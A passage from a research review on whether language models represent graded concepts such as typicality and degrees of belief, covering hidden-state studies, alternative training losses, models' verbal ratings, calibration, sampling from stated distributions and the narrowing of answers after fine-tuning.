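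Jerpelea also tested whether the model represented neighbouring directions as similar. The average hidden states for the eight directions contained a ring, which explained 38% of the variation among them. Of all 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true order fitted best, whereas in the comparison models it fitted no better than most others. Training on single tokens had taught the model degrees of similarity between eight things whose only connection was when they occurred.

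Evidence is weaker for belief states that researchers did not plant. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained language model for groups of features whose values form the corners and interior of a triangle or similar shape. Three of the 13 candidate groups passed the main test, and an intervention supported only one of those three.

### Concepts as hidden causes

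If the hidden cause of a text is a concept, training might teach degrees of belief in concepts too. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove a result of this kind. They assume that a set of concepts c produces both the context x and the next token. Under further conditions, the final hidden state f(x) of a model trained on next tokens is approximately

f(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + b

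Here log p(c | x) is a list of the log-probabilities of every combination of concepts given the context, A is a fixed matrix, and b is a constant vector.

Suppose a story makes it 70% likely that a walker at dusk saw a bird and 30% likely that the walker saw a bat. The log odds of a bird are then 0.85. If birdsong raises the probability of a bird to 90%, the log odds rise to 2.20. By the theorem, the hidden state should move along a bird-versus-bat direction in proportion to the difference, 1.35. Its position along that direction would then represent a degree of belief.

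The proof needs several assumptions:

- The model has learned the true next-token probabilities, which takes enough data, a flexible enough network and successful training.
- Once the concepts are fixed, the context gives no further information about the next token.
- The rows of the output matrix are varied enough to cover every direction in the hidden state.
- The context and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts.
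- The particular tokens used in the proof barely differ in what they imply about the concepts.

The theorem is most accurate when the text almost settles which concepts apply, which leaves little uncertainty to represent. Its concepts are also discrete, so only the reader's confidence in them comes in degrees. The theorem therefore can't show that training teaches a model how typical a penguin is of a bird.

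A hidden state of a few thousand numbers also can't store a separate probability for every combination of concepts, because even twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations.

Liu and colleagues tested the theorem indirectly. In several families of models, they took 27 pairs of inputs that differed in one yes-or-no concept and found the direction that separated each pair. A classifier trained to detect a concept responded much more to that concept's direction than to the other 26. This result fits the theorem, but it would also occur if the model represented every concept as fully on or fully off.

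Shai and colleagues found probabilities in hidden states, while this theorem predicts logarithms of probabilities. These results are compatible because the theorem describes the vector that enters the output layer, where softmax requires logarithms. Balcells and colleagues could read both probabilities and their logarithms from the same models. When they changed the belief in layers from about a third of the way through the network onwards, the log-probabilities in later layers usually changed to match.

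### Losses that group synonyms

Another way to test premise 4 is to change only the training objective. BERT matches human typicality better than the decoders do, but it differs from them in more than its objective, so that comparison doesn't isolate the objective's effect. Chen Shani, who led the comparison, has since worked on two studies that train existing models on sets of words instead of single words.

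In *Beyond Tokens*, Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 3 8B on about 8,000 sentences. They gave each noun a set of alternatives, taken from a dictionary database or suggested by a language model. Some sets contained synonyms and others broader terms, such as "dessert" for "cake". Their loss averages the negative log-probabilities of all the words in the set.

Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani instead add up the probabilities of the words in the set and take the negative logarithm of the total. These are the values of the three losses for the sticker sentence, if the set contains "placed", "put" and "attached" and writers choose them 40, 35 and 25 times in 100:

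| Probabilities of "placed", "put", "attached" | Ordinary loss | Average of the negative logs | Negative log of the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0 |

Only the ordinary loss favours the proportions in which people actually use the words. The averaged loss is lowest when all the words are equally likely, however often people use each one. Iyer and colleagues also tried keeping the ordinary loss and adding a copy of each sentence for every alternative, which they say "effectively flattened the probability distribution". If flattening means losing differences of degree, this training flattens more than next-token prediction does.

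The summed loss does not depend on how the probability is divided within the set, so it teaches the model that the words share a meaning but not how well each one fits. It can even widen the gap between two words in the set. If "placed" has a probability of 0.4, "put" has 0.1, and the rest belongs to words outside the set, the loss pushes up the score of "placed" four times as strongly as that of "put".

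Such training could still improve a model in other ways, but the results from Iyer and colleagues are mixed. Their concept-trained models had the best accuracy on five of seven benchmarks and tied on a sixth. On the seventh, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the best ordinary model scored 87.2% and the best concept-trained model 85.5%. The concept-trained group had more chances to produce a high score, because it included 32 models, compared with only eight ordinary ones given the same amount of extra training.

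The averaged loss made ordinary prediction much worse. On a mixture of text types, training with this loss on broader terms suggested by a language model gave a perplexity of 244, compared with 63 for ordinary training. Adding copies of sentences with the same broader terms gave 56. Adding copies with synonyms instead was slightly worse than ordinary training.

Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani used stricter controls. They trained nine models from three families on 8,000 passages each, drawing the word sets from each model's own top 100 predictions. They then measured how well the similarity between a model's vectors for two sentences followed human ratings of how similar the sentences were. These are some of the correlations, multiplied by 100:

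| Model | No extra training | Ordinary loss | Summed loss | Summed loss, random word sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.3 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.9 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 42.5 | 44.2 | 48.5 | 18.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 48.6 | 49.0 | 50.4 | 41.7 |

The summed loss raised every model's scores, usually by a point or two over ordinary training. Sets of random words lowered the scores, so the benefit depends on grouping related words. Another control used the ordinary loss but gave extra weight to nouns, verbs and adjectives, the only words that had sets. Models trained this way predicted those words better than models trained with the summed loss, but matched human similarity ratings less well.

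Perplexity was one or two points higher across all words than with ordinary further training, but lower for nouns, verbs and adjectives alone. Scores improved a little on tests of scientific knowledge but not on tests of common sense.

Sentence similarity is a matter of degree, so training with a loss that contains no degrees still brought the models' similarity scores closer to human judgments. The researchers next trained all the models on 50,000 sets of three sentences, teaching them to place a sentence near one that follows from it and far from one that contradicts it. The correlations rose to between about 75 and 82, and the versions of each model ended up less than a point apart, including those trained earlier on random sets. Ordinary training had apparently already provided most of what the task needs, in a form that comparing whole vectors doesn't reveal. None of these tests measured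 typicality.

Both studies kept the network's architecture and changed only the loss or the training data. The architecture can therefore support whatever abilities their models gained, so the absence of those abilities after ordinary training isn't due to a structural limit.

### Predicting larger units

Other researchers have changed the architecture as well, so that the model predicts something larger than a token. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, the Large Concept Model of 2024, which predicts a vector for the whole next sentence. The paper's own model, ConceptLM, works with blocks of four tokens. It averages the hidden states in each block, and extra layers predict the next block's average as a weighted mixture of vectors from a learned list. The model adds this prediction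 to its hidden states before choosing tokens.

Each "concept" in ConceptLM is a summary of four neighbouring tokens. These might be "bird sat on the", which psychologists would not call a concept. The mixture has weights, but nothing in the training ties them to how typical an example is or how important a feature is.

ConceptLM improves on ordinary models of similar size. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 version of ConceptLM averaged 45.1% accuracy on nine tasks, compared with 43.5% for a GPT-2 with two extra ordinary layers. An earlier model that also processes text in blocks, but has no list of concepts to predict, reached 45.0%, so most of the gain probably comes from the blocks. Adding the concept losses to the ordinary next-token loss raised a smaller ConceptLM's accuracy from 39.6% to 40.3%.

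Liu, Song and colleagues also converted Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. After further training on 9.6 billion tokens, the converted model averaged 47.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 47.5% for the original architecture trained further on the same text with the ordinary objective.

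## Whether models can state degrees in words and numbers

Premise 5, that a model's text cannot express degrees, is false if taken literally, since a model can write "3 out of 7" or "technically a bird". A weaker version could still be true, namely that the degrees models write are inaccurate, or coarser than the ones they represent internally.

### Reading a rating

Suppose someone asks a model how typical a penguin is as a bird, on a scale where 7 is most typical, and the model gives the answers 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely answer, produces a 3, while the probability-weighted average is 2.9. If the probabilities for an ostrich are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, greedy decoding produces a 3 again, but the average is 3.3. The averages therefore show a difference between two birds that get the same rating under greedy decoding.

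Someone who can't see the probabilities can sample the answer many times and take the mean. In this example, a single answer for the penguin typically differs from the average by about 0.7, and the mean of twenty answers differs from it by about 0.16.

The average mixes the degree of typicality with the model's uncertainty about it. A model that gave the answer 1 a probability of 0.68 and the answer 7 a probability of 0.32 would also average about 2.9, even though it gave no probability to any answer in between.

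Averaging a model's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, usually helps. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) found that these averages generally matched people's ratings of words better than the model's written answers did. But averaging can't restore a distinction that the model barely makes. People rated "bicycle" 6.81 for concreteness and "bid" 3.42. A 3-billion-parameter model's averages were 4.73 and 4.50, while GPT-4o's were 7 and 2.96, further apart than people's. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which used models to score companies' climate disclosures, also found that weighted averages separated strong from weak companies better.

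A longer scale doesn't guarantee finer judgments. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), six models agreed with twelve people most closely on a scale from 0 to 5 and least closely on a scale from 0 to 10.

### Typicality ratings

Heyman and Heyman (2023), in *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, asked the February 2023 version of ChatGPT to rate members of everyday categories. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with Dutch norms and 0.64 with those of younger English speakers, but the results varied greatly by category. ChatGPT agreed with the average Dutch rating better than any of the 28 human raters did for musical instruments, but worse than all of them for birds, where the correlation was only 0.19.

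Later that year, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, asked GPT-4 to rate how typical books were of the mystery and romance genres, and how typical tweets by members of Congress were of each party. GPT-4's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.92 for both genres and 0.85 to 0.89 for the parties.

Part of this success comes from sorting items into the right category, such as recognizing that a cookbook is not a typical mystery. The correlations within a category are a better test of graded judgment. They were 0.76 among mystery books and 0.73 among romances, but 0.58 among Democrats' tweets rated for the Democratic Party. These figures use the mean of twenty answers. Using a single answer lowered the correlations only slightly for books, because GPT-4 gave almost the same number every time, and lowered the correlation for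 the Democrats' tweets to 0.52.

GPT-4 can't have been repeating memorized ratings of the tweets, because the ratings were published in 2023 and the model's training data ended in September 2021.

A more recent paper, *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, also finds good but incomplete agreement, this time comparing ratings of objects more generally. For items in the same category, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For items from different categories, it was 0.29 for GPT-3.5, 0.63 for GPT-5-mini and 0.61 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models did not always do better, as GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 within categories and 0.50 across them.

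The written typicality ratings match people's ratings far better than the vectors Shani and colleagues examined do. This is another sign that whole-vector similarity misses typicality, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the models and items differ.

Some differences of degree are lost in models' output. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* reports that people consider "of" and "because" less concrete than "in" and "more", while the models rated such words uniformly low in concreteness.

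### How strongly a feature belongs to a concept

People accept "Ducks lay eggs" although only female ducks do, and reject "Lions are male" although more lions are male than have manes. Sentences like these, called generics, depend on how common a feature is and on how well it distinguishes the category. Both bear on the importance of a feature within a concept. An earlier psychological study fitted people's acceptance, on a scale from −3 to 3, with the formula

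A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

Here P is how common the feature is, from 0 to 100, and C is how distinctive it is, from −3 to 3. For a rare feature (P = 10), increasing C from 0 to 2 raises acceptance from −1.41 to 0.71. For a common one (P = 90), the same increase raises it only from 1.79 to 2.31.

Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked twelve models to rate the same sentences. When the researchers averaged the ratings within groups of similar models, the averages correlated with people's ratings at 0.79 to 0.87 for how common a feature is and 0.73 to 0.75 for how distinctive it is. Individual models combined the two in roughly the way people do, though less clearly. Their own ratings of commonness and distinctiveness explained 3% to 42% of the variation in their acceptance of sentences that describe features, compared with 55% for people. The models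 relied mostly on whether they judged a sentence to be true.

The researchers then tested whether these written degrees depend on internal ones. In six models, they found a direction in the hidden states for each factor. They took sentences that a model had rated low on a factor and shifted their hidden states along that direction to the positions of sentences it had rated high, and vice versa. Because the positions came from real sentences, the changes were realistic in size. Acceptance changed as expected for both P and C in all six models, and swaps along a random direction had no effect. This is close to the test that premise 5 calls for, because it shows that the output changes with internal degrees. However, Abassy and colleagues measured acceptance by averaging over answer probabilities, so some changes may have been too small to alter the number a model would write.

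Models are less good at adjusting a feature's strength to context. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and "fast". They measured each link by the log-probability of the feature minus that of the most likely next token. If "fast" has a probability of 0.1 and the top token has 0.2, the value is −0.69, and it is zero if "fast" is itself the top token. The link should be strongest in the first of these contexts and weakest in the last, with the second and third about equal:

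- "Airplanes with strong engines are"
- "Airplanes are"
- "Red airplanes are"
- "Airplanes with broken engines are"
- "Slow airplanes are"

The models were Pythia and OLMo 3, without any later training on whole answers. Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant words such as "red". The smallest Pythia model passed this comparison for 71% of pairs, and two larger ones for 95.5%. But strengthening contexts had less effect as models grew. The smallest model ranked "strong engines" above the plain sentence 82% of the time, while the largest OLMo did so about half the time, no better than chance. Models ranked a weakening context above a contradictory one in only 10–24% of cases.

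Some of this may reflect what people tend to write. Someone who mentions an airplane's strong engines may go on to say something other than that it is fast, so a lower probability for "fast" doesn't necessarily mean a weaker belief that the airplane is fast. Mun and colleagues partly address this by having another model judge whether a reader could infer the feature from freely generated text. Those judgments correlated with their measure at 0.88.

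They also trained small models from scratch on stories about two invented categories, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. A model that saw only plain repetitions kept the link in irrelevant contexts 90% of the time, but raised it in strengthening contexts only 3% of the time. For a model trained on text that explained when the feature holds and when it doesn't, the figures were 35% and 62%. Mixing all the kinds of text gave the best overall score, but it was only 51%. The models all had the same architecture, so the differences come from the training text.

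### Vague words and borderline cases

Many words that express degree are vague. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) gives the standard example of "tall". Anyone a millimetre shorter than a tall person also seems tall, so there is no clear boundary between heights that are tall and heights that are not.

Models treat some vague expressions more categorically than people do. "Even Sam passed" suggests that Sam isn't very able, and "only Sam passed" suggests the opposite. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people and the model both rated ability higher for "only" sentences than for "even" sentences, but the difference was 2.20 points for people and 3.58 for the model. The model gave every "only" sentence the maximum rating, while people's ratings varied.

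The opposite problem occurs when a model turns words into quantities. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), Claude Haiku had to act on instructions containing ten intensity words, and it compressed the differences between them in the amounts it chose. The paper doesn't compare the model with people, so English speakers may blur "slightly" and "somewhat" just as much. *VAQUUM* (2025) compared how people and image-processing models use words such as "few" and "many". The models partly agreed with people about which word suited a picture, but how closely depended on the test method.

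Even if each model writes a single label, disagreement among models can show that a case is borderline, as disagreement among McCloskey and Glucksberg's students did for bookends. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed most, both with people and with one another, about the texts that divided human readers.

Models' answers don't reliably reproduce how much people disagree. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.76 with human judgments for gratitude, which people tend to express in recognizable words, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) used models to simulate populations judging whether statements were common sense. Several of the simulated populations put most statements near either extreme.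 The best models' scores correlated with people's at 0.41 to 0.43, whereas scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60.

### Stated confidence and hidden knowledge

A model can also state a degree of belief, for example by writing that it is 70% sure. Such statements are well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it makes with that confidence are true. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites earlier findings that models tend not to express uncertainty and are poorly calibrated when they use numbers.

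Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, ran early experiments on two ways to get a model's assessment of an answer, using three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Asking the model to write a score worked much less well than reading the probability it gave to the token "True" when assessing the answer. For these models, the next-token distribution contained information about confidence that was missing from the written scores.

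In their main study, they tested whether hidden states hold still more information. They used about 1,700 questions with one right answer each, such as who wrote a particular book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They defined knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. For example, two wordings of the right answer and three wrong answers make six pairs, and ranking five of them correctly gives a score of 0.83.

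A linear probe on the hidden states ranked answers better than any measure based on token probabilities. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of the probe's advantage may come from its training on answers labelled right or wrong, which the probability measures did not have.

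The output therefore conveys less information than the hidden states contain. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers recovered part of the difference, raising accuracy by 12% relative to greedy decoding. Accuracy could have risen by a further 40% if the sampled answers had always included the right one. The size of the gap also varies between models with broadly similar architectures, so generating text token by token doesn't cause a fixed loss of information. These results concern degrees of belief in facts, and nobody has yet made the same comparison for typicality.

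### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A language model can describe a probability distribution accurately but fail to sample from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 0.7 and 0.3.

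The error measure was total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If A should have a probability of 0.7, always answering A gives an error of half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. Across five tasks, the average distance was 0.52 when the model produced one outcome per call and 0.03 when it described the distribution. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the distance for single outcomes only to 0.43.

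Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. The scores of the top two tokens sometimes differed by more than 14. A 70-to-30 split requires a difference of about 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) and *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) report the same gap. In the first, a model asked to choose at random among five game controls favoured "up", but its preference changed when the options were reordered. The second describes a prompting method that reduces bias in simulated coin flips through a form of rejection sampling, in which the model accepts or rejects proposed outcomes. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), the gap makes a model's stated probabilities a poor guide to how often it will give each answer.

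However, *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) found that larger models' samples sometimes matched a target distribution more closely than truly random samples would. Such a close match is suspicious because real coin flips often come out uneven. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that models that seem to sample well within one long answer do so by adjusting for the outcomes they have already written. If seven of the first nine outcomes are heads, the model can write tails next to bring the proportions closer to the target.

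Training models to follow instructions makes their sampling worse. Jang and colleagues compared three models with versions that had received this training. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. For a Qwen model that had instead been trained on more text, mostly code, the distance was 0.17. The architecture didn't change, so it can't explain the extra error, although even the original models sampled poorly from some distributions.

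For opinion surveys, the practical remedy is to ask the model to state the distribution in words. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as 100 different people, and the distance between its answers and real American responses was 0.46. Asking once for the share of people who would choose each answer reduced the distance to 0.22. If a simulation needs separate answers, varying the order of the options and the wording of the question reduces it to 0.36.

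The same approach suits graded concepts. A model could call chess a sport every time it is asked, even if it can state that opinion is divided. The collapse of answer probabilities may also limit how much averaging over them helps, which would fit the tiny gain Le Mens and colleagues got from averaging GPT-4's book ratings.

### Narrower answers after training

Psychologists also measure typicality by asking people to name members of a category, because typical members tend to come to mind first. This works less well with models because their answers are more uniform. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, eight times per model. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", which 31% of people give first. Across 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of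 people's. About 14% of people name an orange first when asked for a fruit, but models did so in only 3 of 828 answers.

These shares would make a poor typicality scale because they separate the top item from the others but barely order the others. Parikh notes that the comparison is inexact, since people listed as many members as they could and only their first answers count here.

Longer lists show a similar difference. In *Subcategory vs category fluency*, people listing foods named many fruits, including strawberries, pineapples and figs, while the only fruits the model named were apples and bananas. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers and eight models to name kinds of 187 things, such as dogs and drinking glasses. Only 24% of the five kinds the best model named most readily matched people's.

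Models did somewhat better at recognizing typical members. Pedrotti and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to two sentences, one about the kind people named most readily and one about the kind they named least readily. Llama 3.1 70B assigned the higher probability to the sentence about the more typical kind in 70% of cases where people's responses differed greatly and in 59% where they differed little, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

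Researchers often blame the narrowing on preference training, which rewards answers that people or other models prefer. Parikh's results suggest that it happens mostly at an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% at that stage, then only to 57% after preference and reward training. The original model already tended to rank those answers first. But Jang and colleagues found that sampling got worse at every stage in an older OLMo model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the stage responsible varies between model families, and that some models' answers are too varied.

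The same paper describes one way preference training can contribute. People who compare answers tend to favour the one to which the original model assigned a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. Researchers call this "typicality bias", but "typicality" here means how conventional a text is, not how well something represents its category, as a robin represents birds.

A short calculation shows the effect. Preference training commonly maximizes the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the original model. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to p × e^(r/β), where p is its original probability and r its reward. If the reward includes a bonus of α log p for conventional answers, the new probability is proportional to p raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α equal to β, training squares each probability and rescales the results:

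| Answer to "Name a bird" | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| robin | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| dove | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| vulture | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The order of the birds survives, but the differences between them grow, and a small sample of answers may leave the vulture out altogether.

Raising the temperature flattens such a distribution, but *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that, at every temperature tested, models' word associations were still less varied than those of 100 people. The associations also generally became less like typical human ones as the temperature rose.

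Prompting for variety can replace one common answer with another. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan". Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from 2025, instead asks for several answers with their probabilities, so that a program can draw from the stated distribution. Jang and colleagues did essentially the same when they asked for a description, and the two methods performed about equally well on their survey questions.

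Developers can also change how they train models. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several such methods, including Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on many different valid outputs, and DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers when selecting examples for preference training.
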